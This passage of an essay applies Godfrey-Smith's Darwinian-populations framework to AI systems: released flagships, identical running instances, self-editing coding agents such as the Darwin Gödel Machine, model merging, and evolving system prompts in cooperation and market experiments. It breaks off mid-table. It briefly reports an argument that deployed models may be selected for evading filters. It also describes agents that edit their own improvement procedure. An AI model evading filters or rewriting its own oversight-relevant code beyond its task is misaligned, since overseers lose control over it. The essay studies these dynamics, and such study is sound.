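The protest kept GPT-4o in use for longer but gave it no known offspring. Dennett had complained that Godfrey-Smith's book paid too little attention to the gradient between differential replication and differential persistence. The distinction matters here because a model does not add to a line of descent merely by surviving, although continued use could help it influence its successors, for example by producing more conversations for them to learn from.

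Both reversals also depended on storage. OpenAI could restore an old version of GPT-4o because it still had the file, whereas a wild population usually cannot recover a type that has died out. Withdrawing a flagship is therefore less final than an animal's death. OpenAI had planned neither reversal, so the developer also has less control over a flagship's fate than the word "directed" may suggest.

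### Where a flagship series falls

These scores are inferences, and the lack of information about training recipes makes several of them tentative.

H, the fidelity of heredity, is low for the weights of flagships that developers train from scratch. It is intermediate for behaviour. Some behaviour passes from one model to the next through outputs, but much of the resemblance between successive models comes from shared data. H is probably high for the recipes, since companies can copy files exactly, but outsiders cannot check how much of each recipe companies keep.

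V, the abundance of variation, is low among released flagships because there are few of them. It may be high among the experimental models and recipes inside a company. The public selects from the small released population, while engineers select from the larger internal one.

C, the continuity of the fitness landscape, is intermediate at best. An added training signal was enough to turn GPT-4o from an accepted product into one that OpenAI withdrew within days. But this is a single, unusually visible case, and most small changes to a flagship probably attract little notice.

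S, the dependence of success on intrinsic character, is intermediate. Developers choose models largely for their abilities, and GPT-4o's manner helped bring it back. But a new GPT model also starts with ChatGPT's users, OpenAI's reputation and a place on the model menu. Users were attached to GPT-4o partly because of its character and partly because of the time they had already spent with it.

α, reproductive competition, is high within a series. A company has limited computing power and staff for its next major model, so pursuing one recipe usually means postponing another. Competition for users is less strict, because a company can offer an old model beside a new one, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o returned.

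Outside the five parameters, the population is small, and variation and selection are both highly directed. These features place the released models well away from the paradigm region. The models can still improve quickly, because engineers make up for the small population by choosing promising changes and testing them.

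## Running copies of a single model

A flagship series has too few members for natural selection to work reliably without engineers' guidance. A single popular flagship may have many thousands of running copies at once, which would be enough for even small inherited advantages to spread. But the copies all have the same weights, so none has an inherited advantage over another.

### A thousand copies and no response

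Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances of one model, and the instances on servers near large cities get the most requests. Every night the company shuts down the 500 least-used instances and starts a duplicate of each of the others. Half of the population leaves two successors and half leaves none, which would be very strong selection in a herd of cattle. Yet the next day's instances have exactly the same weights as before, and they would have the same weights if the company had kept the least-used half instead.

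The result is the same if the company selects for quality. Suppose users approve of 70 per cent of all answers but 74 per cent of those from the 500 highest-rated instances, which happened to get easier questions. In the breeder's equation, D is 4 points but h² is zero, so R is zero and approval returns to 70 per cent.

Instances with identical weights can give different answers to the same question. One reason is that a model usually chooses each token partly at random. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why answers vary even when engineers switch this randomness off. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. With three-digit precision, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and so does adding another 4. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A server processes requests in batches,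 and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server.

*The Unseen Variable* describes a test in which Thinking Machines sent the same request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 answers were the same.

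These differences come from an instance's surroundings, just as a possum's survival can depend on where lightning strikes. If one instance gives an unusually good answer because its server was lightly loaded, a duplicate of it is no more likely than any other instance to do the same.

### Copying errors in cells and computers

Boudry and Friederich cite a DNA copying error rate of about 1 in 100,000 letters before repair and at most about 1 in 10 billion after. A human cell has about 6 billion letters of DNA, so repair cuts the expected number of errors per division from about 60,000 to less than one. Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book uses a slightly higher rate, 3 in 10 billion, which gives about 1.8 mutations per division. At that rate, two cells that are each 40 divisions from their common ancestor differ by about 144 mutations.

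Boudry and Friederich give no single figure for digital copying, because the error rate depends on the equipment and on disturbances such as cosmic rays. The raw rate matters less than it does in a cell, because software can check a whole copy and reject it. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights has 1.6 trillion bits, so at DNA's error rate after repair, each copy would contain about 160 wrong bits. But a computer can calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit in the file. If the copy's checksum differs from the original's, the computer discards the copy and tries again.

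A fault can change a weight in a server's memory while an instance is running. The instance may then behave differently, but the next one loads its weights from the stored file, so the change disappears.

Because the copies are exact, H (the fidelity of heredity) is about as high as it can be, and V (the abundance of variation) is almost zero. Adding more copies does not raise V, since a million exact copies contain no more variation than a thousand.

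### One individual or a thousand?

Identical copies may not seem to form a population. Dandelions raise a similar problem because they can produce seeds without sex, and these seeds grow into plants that are genetically almost identical to their parent. In 1977, the biologist Daniel Janzen argued that, for evolutionary purposes, all these plants are parts of one scattered individual, like a large tree without a trunk. On this view, 1,000 instances of a model would be parts of one individual, not a population of 1,000.

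Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, counts exact duplicates as separate individuals, provided we can tell roughly where one ends and another begins, and which came from which. He rejects counting them as one individual because bacteria would then not normally reproduce when they divide, and it would not count as natural selection if one strain replaced another because it could survive a toxin.

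By that standard there are 1,000 instances. Each one, including the overnight "duplicates", is the offspring of the stored file, not of another instance. The instances are therefore a single generation of siblings with no offspring of their own, whereas the cells of a body descend from one another through many divisions.

### How body cells lost their independence

A large population can have plenty of variation and still evolve very little, as the cells of a human body do. Godfrey-Smith quotes an estimate by the biologists Austin Burt and Robert Trivers that a human body has about 10 trillion cells and a trillion cell divisions a day. At one error per billion letters of DNA, every possible single-letter mutation arises hundreds of times a day. Some of these mutations help a cell to divide faster or live longer. But even a helpful mutation in a skin cell dies with the body, because skin cells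 do not become eggs or sperm.

To explain this, Godfrey-Smith uses a second space, which describes how collections of living things reproduce. It has three axes:

- B, the bottleneck, is how far the life cycle narrows to a small stage, such as a single cell, before a new collective grows.
- G, reproductive specialization, is how far only certain parts can give rise to a new collective.
- I, integration, is how far the parts divide up the work and depend on one another.

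Humans score high on all three. An oak also grows from a single cell but has much less reproductive specialization, since each of its branches can produce pollen and acorns. A slime mould forms when many separate cells crawl together, so it has no narrow bottleneck, although only some of its cells become spores. A herd of buffalo that grows and splits scores low on all three.

High scores for a body tend to make its cells less Darwinian. Because of the bottleneck, all the cells descend recently from one fertilized egg, so they differ little. But a mutation in the egg reaches every cell, which helps whole bodies differ from one another. O'Connor points out in her review that reproductive specialization affects S. Once only the germ line (the cells that lead to eggs and sperm) can found a new body, a cell's long-term success depends mostly on its position.

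Godfrey-Smith calls this process de-Darwinizing. It probably began when some single-celled organisms divided and their daughter cells stayed together. As these groups became better at reproducing as units, selection acted more on the groups and less on the cells inside them. Something similar happened to mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food. They descend from free-living bacteria and still divide on their own schedule, but most of their genes have moved to the cell's nucleus.

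De-Darwinizing is a matter of degree and can be reversed. In the symposium with his colleagues, Dennett notes that body cells compete less than their free-living ancestors did, except when they become cancerous.

Instances are in a similar position but have a different history. They have no free-living ancestors that once competed with one another, so strictly speaking they have not been de-Darwinized. Engineers made them nearly identical from the start by loading them all from one file.

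### The checkpoint as a germ line

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from some point in training. A developer can load a checkpoint onto servers for the public to use and also keep it for further training. The stored checkpoint then resembles a germ line, and the copies running on the servers resemble body cells.

The comparison works well for B and fairly well for G. All the instances start from one file, so a change to that file reaches every instance started afterwards, much as a mutation in an egg reaches the whole body. Only the copy in the training cluster normally leads to a new version of the model. S is low, as it is in body cells, because two copies of the same file can have completely different prospects if one goes to the research department and the other to a customer-service desk.

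But a served copy differs from the checkpoint only in how people use it. A developer who lost the checkpoint could resume training from the weights on a server, whereas a skin cell cannot naturally grow into a person. A model is more like an apple variety. All Red Delicious trees descend through cuttings from a single tree in Iowa, and a grower can take the next cutting from any of them.

The comparison also fails for I, because instances usually do not depend on one another. If half of them stopped, the only effect on the rest would be more work, unless they belonged to a team of agents. A more basic problem is that Godfrey-Smith designed B, G and I for collectives whose parts reproduce themselves, but instances rely on other software to start new ones.

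The separation between germ line and body weakens further when records of a model's use enter later training. Conversations with ChatGPT may become training data, so what an instance writes today could affect a future model, as if what happened to a skin cell could alter the body's eggs.

Suppose random word choices lead a model to use an analogy in 3 per cent of its answers. Users like analogies, so 12 per cent of the highly rated answers contain one. If the developer trains the next model on those highly rated answers, that model will probably use analogies more often. Training on logged answers can therefore pass on random differences that a duplicate of the model would not have inherited.

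The instances themselves still do not evolve. The developer pools answers from all of them, and every instance of the next model gets the same weights. No new instance resembles a particular old one more than the other new instances do, so Lewontin's heredity condition fails for instances. Selection among ways of answering changes the series of models.

### What would make instances more Darwinian

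Running copies of a model would be closer to a paradigm Darwinian population if they differed in ways that their successors kept. Compression is a simple way to create such differences. A company could run an 8-bit version of a model on some servers and a cheaper 4-bit version on others, then start more copies of whichever gave better value. This would be selection, but with only two variants it would make one more common without producing anything new, like the competition between bacteria in Lewontin's flask.

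Persistent memory could supply far more variation. Some agents keep notes from one session to the next, and two agents with the same weights may come to work differently because their notes differ. If new agents start with copies of a successful agent's notes, those differences become heritable, although the evolution is then mainly in the notes.

Companies can also test variants side by side on users. Suppose 500 instances run version A and 500 run version B, and the company keeps the version users prefer. If it bases the next two versions on the winner and repeats this every week, improvements can accumulate.

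The population that evolves in such a test consists of the two versions, not the 1,000 instances. Running many instances mainly makes the comparison more accurate. If users approve of 70 per cent of A's answers and 70.5 per cent of B's, a thousand ratings of each version would not reliably show the difference, but 100,000 of each probably would.

Boudry reports an argument by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that, after an AI model is released, platforms may select for engagement or for evading filters even if the developer selected for docility. Boudry replies that many people choosing for different purposes are more like a scattered group of breeders than like blind natural selection. Either way, a platform's choices can change a model only if they act on differences that copies keep. For example, sending more users to one of two identical instances does not change the model.

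### Scores for instances and body cells

The scores for instances are inferences from how people store and run models, on the assumption that every instance has the same weights and no lasting memory.

| Parameter | Instances of one model | Cells of one human body |
|---|---|---|
| H, fidelity of heredity | High, with practically exact copies | High, with a few mutations per division |
| V, abundance of variation | Practically none | Low |
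| S, dependence on intrinsic character | Low | Low |
| α, reproductive competition | High when computing power is scarce, otherwise low | Low, except in cancer |

C, the continuity of the fitness landscape, has no effect on the instances, because they all occupy the same point on it. Competition does not affect their evolution either. When all the chips are in use, starting one instance may mean stopping another, but the new one is identical. The instances are perfectly exchangeable in Matthewson's sense, but none has a useful new trait that could spread.

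In the second space, a model together with its instances scores high on B, fairly high on G and low on I. Its G score falls as developers rely more on conversation records in training.

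## Models and agents bred by automated search

Identical instances cannot evolve because they have no differences to pass on. Some researchers introduce differences by writing a program that copies an AI system, changes the copy, tests it, and uses the results to decide which systems to copy next. Such a search can meet Lewontin's conditions by design, and it keeps a full record of descent. Researchers can also repeat it with selection switched off, which nobody can do with the models on Hugging Face.

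### Agents that rewrite their own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested each change instead.

The members of their population are coding agents. Each agent combines a language model with fixed weights and a folder of Python code that gives the model its tools and instructions. Only the code evolves. The first agent had a tool for running commands and an editing tool that could only show or replace a whole file.

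Each new agent arises in five steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of every working agent so far.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, whatever its score. Otherwise the program discards it.

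The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to a weight, w:

w = s / (1 + n), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5)))

Here x is the share of tasks an agent has solved, and n is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent with no such children has a weight of 0.5 if it solves half its tasks and about 0.05 if it solves a fifth, so the program is about a tenth as likely to choose the weaker agent. Once the better agent has nine such children, its weight also falls to 0.05. The program therefore favours agents that solve more tasks, but eventually chooses those it has passed over.

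The first agent solved 20.0 per cent of its tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python projects. After the search had produced 80 new agents, the best one solved 50.0 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The improvements accumulated along lines of descent. Agents gained an editing tool that could replace a single passage, then began making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best.

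### What selection added

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a subset of 50 tasks, on which the first agent scored 14.0 per cent.

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always edits the newest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

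Zhang and colleagues present the last version as a test of the archive, but it also stops scores from affecting which agents reproduce. The newest agent always becomes the next parent, even if it is worse than the one before. Variation is still directed, because o1 studies failures and proposes remedies, but the agents gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot.

This is unusually direct evidence that selection can matter a lot even when something intelligent designs the variants. How much it matters depends on the designer. If o1's proposals had nearly always worked, selection would have made little difference. The comparison may somewhat exaggerate selection's contribution, because in the last version a damaged agent also has to make the next edit, so errors can compound.

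Compared with the version that always edits the best agent, which is the fairer baseline, the archive adds about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a search that always builds on the current best would probably have abandoned that line. The archive keeps less fit agents available, so the search can cross a dip in the fitness landscape. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap there is probably not just luck.

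Luck inflated some of the scores. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0 per cent of the 50 tasks that the search used to compare agents, but only 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark. The first agent scored about the same on both. The highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, which offspring do not inherit.

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, estimated the size of this effect for Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In each of eight rounds, they tried new versions of the chatbot's standing instructions on users and kept the one that brought the most people back the next day, or the current version if no new one beat it. The measured gains combine to an improvement of 29.4 per cent, or 13.2 per cent after correcting for versions that won partly by luck.

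### Judging an agent by its descendants

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) judges coding agents by their descendants, as dairy farmers judge a bull by the milk its daughters give. The paper tests how well an agent's own score predicts the best score among its descendants.

It is a poor predictor. In a family tree produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine's method, the correlation was 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot. (A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.) For SICA, an earlier system that edits its best agent, the correlations were 0.444 on the SWE-bench tasks and 0.274 on Polyglot.

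Wang and colleagues instead pool the results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade:

clade score = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

If an agent solved 4 of 10 tasks and its descendants solved 27 of 40, its clade score is 31 out of 50, or 62 per cent. To keep the comparison fair, the test of this measure excluded the agent itself and the branch that contained its best descendant. The correlations were then 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot.

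These figures are weighted toward agents that had more tests. Without the weighting, the lead on SWE-bench is much smaller, with 0.512 against 0.444 for SICA and 0.406 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Each figure also comes from a different family tree, so the methods were not compared on the same agents.

Choosing parents by clade score produced an agent that solved 34 of the 60 tasks (56.7 per cent), compared with 32 (53.3 per cent) for the Darwin Gödel Machine under the same conditions. The saving in computer time was clearer, at 517 processor-hours instead of 1,231. A longer search on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. The resulting agent also beat its ancestor by about 5 points on tasks the search had never used.

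A child starts with an exact copy of its parent's code, so H, the fidelity of heredity, is high for everything the edit doesn't change. The weak correlations therefore don't necessarily mean that H is low. A good parent might have disappointing descendants for at least three other reasons.

Measurement error is part of the explanation. On a ten-task test, an agent that can solve half of all tasks will solve at most three or at least seven about a third of the time. Such errors weaken any correlation, and pooling results across a whole clade reduces them. Continuity (C) may also be low. If a small edit can change the score a great deal, the child of a good agent may be bad. The score may also measure the wrong trait, since an agent may be good at fixing other people's programs and poor at improving its own, or the reverse.

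The published correlations cannot separate these causes. But they show that H has to be given for a specific trait here, as it was for the dogs that inherited coat colour but hardly inherited temperament, because H is high for an agent's code and much lower for the success of the line the agent founds.

Newer systems also let branches learn from one another. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent that has failed a task studies how an agent from another branch approached it, then adapts what it learned to its own code without copying the other agent's files. This is a mild form of horizontal transmission, much like gene transfer between bacteria.

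Their full method raised the Polyglot score of an agent based on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent without changing the model's weights. Several kinds of edit contributed to this gain, so the figure does not show how much came from borrowing. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes two related systems: Group-Evolving Agents, which also combines branches, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves the coding agent together with another agent that reviews its work.

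### Merging models that compete for questions

Automated search can also breed the weights themselves. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes a method from Sakana AI that merges models without training them. The method keeps a fixed-size archive of models, with 15 places in the experiment on language models. To make a new model, the program takes two parents and cuts their lists of weights at the same random point. It mixes the parents' weights in one proportion before the cut and the reverse after it, for example 80 to 20 and then 20 to 80. The new model enters the archive only if it beats the worst one there, which it replaces.

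The models compete for credit on test questions. Each question is worth a limited amount, which the models that answer it share. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, a model's fitness is:

fitness = sum over all questions of s × c / z^α

Here s is the model's score on a question, z is the total score of all the models in the archive on that question, and c is the number of points the question is worth. Suppose 20 models can all answer the same ten easy questions, and one of them can also answer a hard question. If α is 1 and each question is worth one point, each model earns half a point in total from the easy questions, while the model that answers the hard question earns a full point for it. If α is 0, every correct answer earns a full point, so that model earns ten times as much from the easy questions as from the hard one.

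Abrantes and colleagues describe an α of 0 as no competition. In an experiment with small networks that recognise handwritten digits, lower values of α gave faster early progress but worse final results, because the population lost its variety too soon.

Their α sets how much the search rewards rare abilities, whereas Godfrey-Smith's measures reproductive competition. The archive has a fixed number of places, so every new member pushes another out, and competition in Godfrey-Smith's sense is high at every setting of their α, including 0. Sterelny had pointed out that strong competition magnifies a fit variant's advantage. Here, though, the advantage of a new skill shrinks as the skill spreads, which slows its takeover and preserves V, the abundance of variation.

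In the language-model experiment, one parent was a mathematics specialist and the other was good at shopping on a simulated website.

| Model | Mathematics (%) | Shopping (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 74.2 | 0.0 |
| Shopping specialist | 6.3 | 88.9 |
| Merged model, average of three runs | 40.2 | 86.8 |

The merged model kept nearly all of one parent's skill and just over half of the other's. It averaged 63.5, compared with 60.1 for a standard genetic algorithm without credit sharing. The method also favors pairs of parents with complementary strengths, but removing that preference lowered the average only to 63.0, a drop within the variation between runs.

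Merging can pass on abilities that nobody selects for. In another experiment, the program bred image generators using only Japanese captions, and the resulting model could still handle English, as several of its parents could. As with simpler merging methods, the parents have to be close relatives. Abrantes and colleagues suggest that models that evolve together will face pressure to stay compatible, since a model that drifts too far from the others can no longer have viable offspring. They did not test this, but such pressure would make groups of compatible models resemble biological species.

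### A swarm without offspring

Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, writes that "heritable variation is not naturally present in modern AI systems". He attributes this to training, which pushes models towards the same best solution. He proposes to keep a swarm of models different by repeatedly making small random changes to their coefficients, the numbers that determine their predictions.

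This makes the typical model worse, but it can help the swarm when conditions change. Suppose the best value of a coefficient is 0 and will jump to 1 or −1, with no warning which. A model trained on past data stays at 0, and after the jump its squared error on that coefficient is 1. If the swarm also contains mutants at 1 and −1, one of them is already right. The swarm gives more weight to models that have recently been accurate, so that mutant soon dominates its predictions.

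Kruijssen proves that the expected error of the best member just after a jump is lower than a single model's, and approaches zero as the swarm grows. Part of this is guaranteed, because the swarm includes the original model, so its best member can never be worse. Identifying the best member takes new data. In tests on artificial regression problems, the swarm supplied the best model after about 80 per cent of changes. It worked best when the mutations moved the models about as fast as the environment changed.

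Kruijssen uses "heritable" to mean persistent. Each model keeps its mutations and adds new ones, but no model has offspring, so the swarm does not meet Lewontin's heredity condition. It is more like a collection of models suited to different conditions than a population that evolves to suit new ones. His general statement is true of the identical instances of one model but too strong for AI as a whole, since fine-tuned models and self-editing agents inherit differences from their parents.

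### Measured ruggedness

Searches like these can also show how smooth a fitness landscape is, because they record the scores of many similar variants. Zhu and colleagues measured this for prompts, the instructions given to a model, with a tool from geology called the semivariogram:

γ(d) = half the average squared difference in accuracy between prompts a distance d apart

A pair of prompts that scores 70 and 74 per cent contributes 8 to the average, and a pair that scores 60 and 80 contributes 200. On a smooth landscape, γ is small for similar prompts and rises slowly with distance, whereas on a rugged one it rises quickly and levels off, because even fairly similar prompts score no more alike than distant ones. Zhu and colleagues measured distance with a program that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together.

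They found that the landscapes for writing financial formulas and for operating everyday apps were rugged. The landscape for labelling items in financial documents was smoother, and accuracy stayed correlated over about four times the distance. All the prompts came from the searches, so the measurements describe the regions the searches visited.

Of three search methods, an analytical method came first on one rugged task and a genetic algorithm on the other, so ruggedness did not determine which method won. But the winning margins were at most about a percentage point, or two or three tasks, which makes the rankings weak evidence about which method suits which landscape.

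In *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mapped searches in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the code for an algorithm. They covered six design tasks and six now-old models, and concluded that the landscapes were rugged, with many separate peaks, but varied in shape with the task. In four tasks that involved packing boxes or planning routes, most algorithms scored fairly close to the best. In the task of finding a formula for bacterial growth, 98 per cent scored far from the best, and a small change to a formula often changed its accuracy greatly. In a task that involved driving a simulated car up a hill, algorithms tended to do either very well or very badly.

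In those maps, two algorithms are neighbours if the language model produced one from the other, however different their code may be. The landscape therefore depends partly on what proposes the changes. This complicates C, under which a small change can be identified without knowing where it came from. For example, a careless programmer may be much more likely than an expert to break the same program.

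Only 41 of the 80 new agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced on SWE-bench could still edit code. When the first agent made every edit, only 26 of 80 could. Agents that had improved their own tools were apparently better at making changes that did not break the agents they produced. Selection had made new variants less likely to fail, although the code was just as fragile.

Fragile code can still give a fairly smooth average score. In the *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu and colleagues assume a simplified agent with L features, of which d are wrong, and tasks that each need k randomly chosen features to be right. The chance of solving a task is then:

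P = ((L − d) / L)^k

In a simple model, an agent has 100 features, 20 of them wrong, and each task needs four features to be right. The agent solves about 41 per cent of tasks, and correcting one more feature raises this to 43 per cent. Performance on a single task doesn't improve until all four of its features are right. But different tasks need different features, so the average over many tasks rises with each correction. Real agents may behave differently, because the model assumes that features never interfere with one another.

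A single wrong character can stop a program from running, whereas Ritch found that a model's predictions changed smoothly as he added noise to its weights. Yet Abrantes and colleagues left random mutation out of their experiments with large models because it does not work well there. The two findings are compatible, because mutations can change a model's predictions gradually and still almost never improve them.

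The number of weights probably explains much of the difficulty. If a model has n weights, only about 1/√n of a random step typically lies along any one direction. That is about 1 part in 139 for the digit recognisers, which have 19,210 weights and did evolve with random mutation, and about 1 part in 84,000 for a model with 7 billion weights. A merge avoids this problem by moving between two models that already work, as long as the models partway between them do not perform much worse.

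### Which scores the experimenters chose

The placements here are still inferences, but the evidence is more direct than for other AI populations because the researchers wrote the rules of reproduction themselves. For the same reason, some scores reflect the researchers' choices and others what they discovered.

| Parameter | Self-editing agents | Merged models |
|---|---|---|
| H | Fixed as high for unedited code; found to be lower for success | Found to be intermediate, varying by skill |
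| V | Intermediate, with the number of offspring fixed and their features discovered | Fixed as low, since all variation comes from the starting models |
| C | Found to be low for single edits, perhaps higher for average scores | Found to be high between close relatives and low between distant ones |
| S | Fixed as high, apart from luck in testing | Fixed as high |
| α | Fixed as high | Fixed as high |

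S, the dependence of success on intrinsic character, is high because every agent runs on the same language model, faces much the same tests, and gets no advantage from a famous publisher or a good release date. The shared model still affects which code works. The best Polyglot agent had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, and when Zhang and colleagues ran it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 36.8 per cent, barely above the first agent's 35.6.

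α is high for the self-editing agents because the number of offspring is fixed, so a child for one parent means one fewer for the others. But no agent ever leaves the archive, so they compete to reproduce without competing to survive. Few wild populations are like this.

Kruijssen's swarm has no scores for H or α, because its members do not reproduce. Its V is high by design.

Automated search can change parts of the search procedure that people fixed in earlier systems. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns an agent's failures into instructions for its next edit, and no agent could change it. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes that procedure part of the code that agents can edit, so their descendants can inherit changes to how the population generates variation.

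## Strategies and personas passed on as text

Agents that edit their own code pass on changes in a programming language, but agents can also inherit changes written in plain English. A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, can make a model act as a patient tutor or give only brief answers, with the same weights. New agents can inherit these prompts, along with notes, advice and character descriptions, without any change to the weights.

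The members of these populations are texts, which are scaffolded reproducers, like viruses. But a language model often rewrites a text when passing it on, so copying and variation can happen in one step.

### Ten generations of donors

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early experiment of this kind with models that are now old. Twelve agents, all using the same model, started with 10 units of a resource each and played 12 rounds of a donor game. In each round, the agents formed random pairs, and the donor in each pair decided how much to give. The recipient got two units for each unit given. Donors and recipients then swapped roles and changed partners for the next round. A donor could see what its recipient last gave, what that recipient's partner gave before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

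If every donor gives everything, a pair's 20 units become 30 in the first round, and the total doubles in each later round. The average agent finishes with 30,720 units. But any agent does better by keeping its units while the others give.

Each agent writes a one-sentence strategy before playing. After the game, the six richest agents survive and six new ones replace the rest. Each new agent receives the strategies and scores of all six survivors and an instruction to modify this advice into its own strategy. The process runs for ten generations.

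Recipients in the last round have an unfair advantage. If every agent gave everything, half would finish with 61,440 units and the other half with none, so survival would depend entirely on the order of play. Vallinder and Hughes therefore ran each generation's game twice, so that every agent was a last-round recipient once. This raised Godfrey-Smith's S, the degree to which differences in reproductive success depend on intrinsic features.

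Over five runs per model, average resources grew with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Two of the Claude runs failed. Their first generations gave away 44 and 47 per cent of their resources on average, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in the three runs that succeeded. When donors could also spend their own resources to destroy a recipient's, the Claude groups did better. The Gemini groups did worse, because they used this punishment in 14 per cent of encounters.

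The strategies also became more elaborate. One Claude strategy from the tenth generation specified an opening gift of 62 per cent, separate weights for three earlier donations, and a bonus for the final 14 per cent of rounds. The bonus never took effect, because agents did not know how many rounds remained. A useless clause like this can persist because it is harmless and sits in the same sentence as useful ones.

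Parents are hard to identify here because a newcomer has six possible ones, and the model may blend their advice, follow one of them or ignore them all.

The model may also make some changes more often than others. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Suppose the average gift is 48 per cent and the survivors' average is 50. If the six newcomers copied the survivors exactly, the next generation would average 50. If the newcomers instead gave 54, the average would be 52. Selection and rewriting would each contribute two points, and these contributions are the two terms of the Price equation. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they could not rule out a bias in the model's changes.

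### A market with a neutral control

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) added a control for this bias and used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each run, 20 agents that differ only in their system prompts answer one question per round for 25 rounds. The questions involve multiplying five-digit numbers. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer.

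In one market, a wrong answer costs 500 units. In the other, errors are free but each output token costs one unit. When an agent goes bankrupt, the program picks a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors, and the model rewrites the parent's prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the rewriting model has access to the payment rules or the results. In the neutral control, the program removes two random agents each round and replaces them with offspring of random parents.

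| Condition | Accuracy, first and last rounds (%) | Tokens per answer, first and last rounds | Founding lineages left at the end, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37 to 94 | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge per token | 37 to 10 | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| No selection | 38 to 67 | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

Accuracy rose by 29 points in the control, though with only ten runs this could be chance. If the rise is real, rewriting alone tended to produce prompts that made the model work more carefully. Selection would then explain only part of the 57-point rise in the first market. Subtracting 29 from 57 probably understates the effect of selection, because the control replaced two agents per round and the first market replaced fewer than one, so the control's prompts were rewritten more.

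The second market is clearer evidence, because selection there pushed accuracy in the opposite direction from the control. That market rewarded short answers but not correct ones, and one of the evolved prompts began "You are a silent calculator". The model needs to write out its working to get such sums right, so selection for short answers also favoured wrong ones. Biologists call traits linked in this way correlated traits.

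The payment rules may also explain why so few lineages survived in the second market. An agent in the first market breaks even at 80 per cent accuracy, and the final population was well above that. An agent in the second breaks even at 100 tokens, but the final average was 160, so bankruptcies continued. In eight of the ten runs, every final agent descended from a single founder.

Each new prompt in this experiment has one recorded parent, so its descent is certain. The wording changes a good deal at each step, but new prompts retain enough of their parent's effect for selection to transform the population in 25 rounds.

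### When imitators copy only a label

Another recent experiment uses larger groups but passes on much less. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each choose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, collective or selfish. Each model had already written hundreds of strategies for each attitude. After every generation, a user compares results with a random other user and copies that user's model and attitude with probability:

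P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b − a)))

Here a is the user's own payoff and b is the other's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Equal payoffs give a probability of 50 per cent, and even the largest possible gap raises it only to 73 per cent.

The imitator then draws a new strategy at random from those the chosen model wrote with the chosen attitude. Suppose one selfish GPT strategy earns 0.7 when others of its kind average 0.5. Its imitators can expect to earn 0.5, because they copy only its label. H is almost perfect for the label but zero for whatever made that strategy earn more. There are only six combinations of model and attitude, so selection can change how common each one is but can't create anything new, as in Queller's populations of DNA letters.

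Willis and colleagues used three games: paying into a common fund, preventing a shared disaster and harvesting a shared resource. They scored welfare from 0 for the worst possible total to 100 for the best.

| Game | Collective users in groups of 4 (%) | Welfare | Collective users in groups of 64 (%) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 40 | 65 | 11 | 4 |
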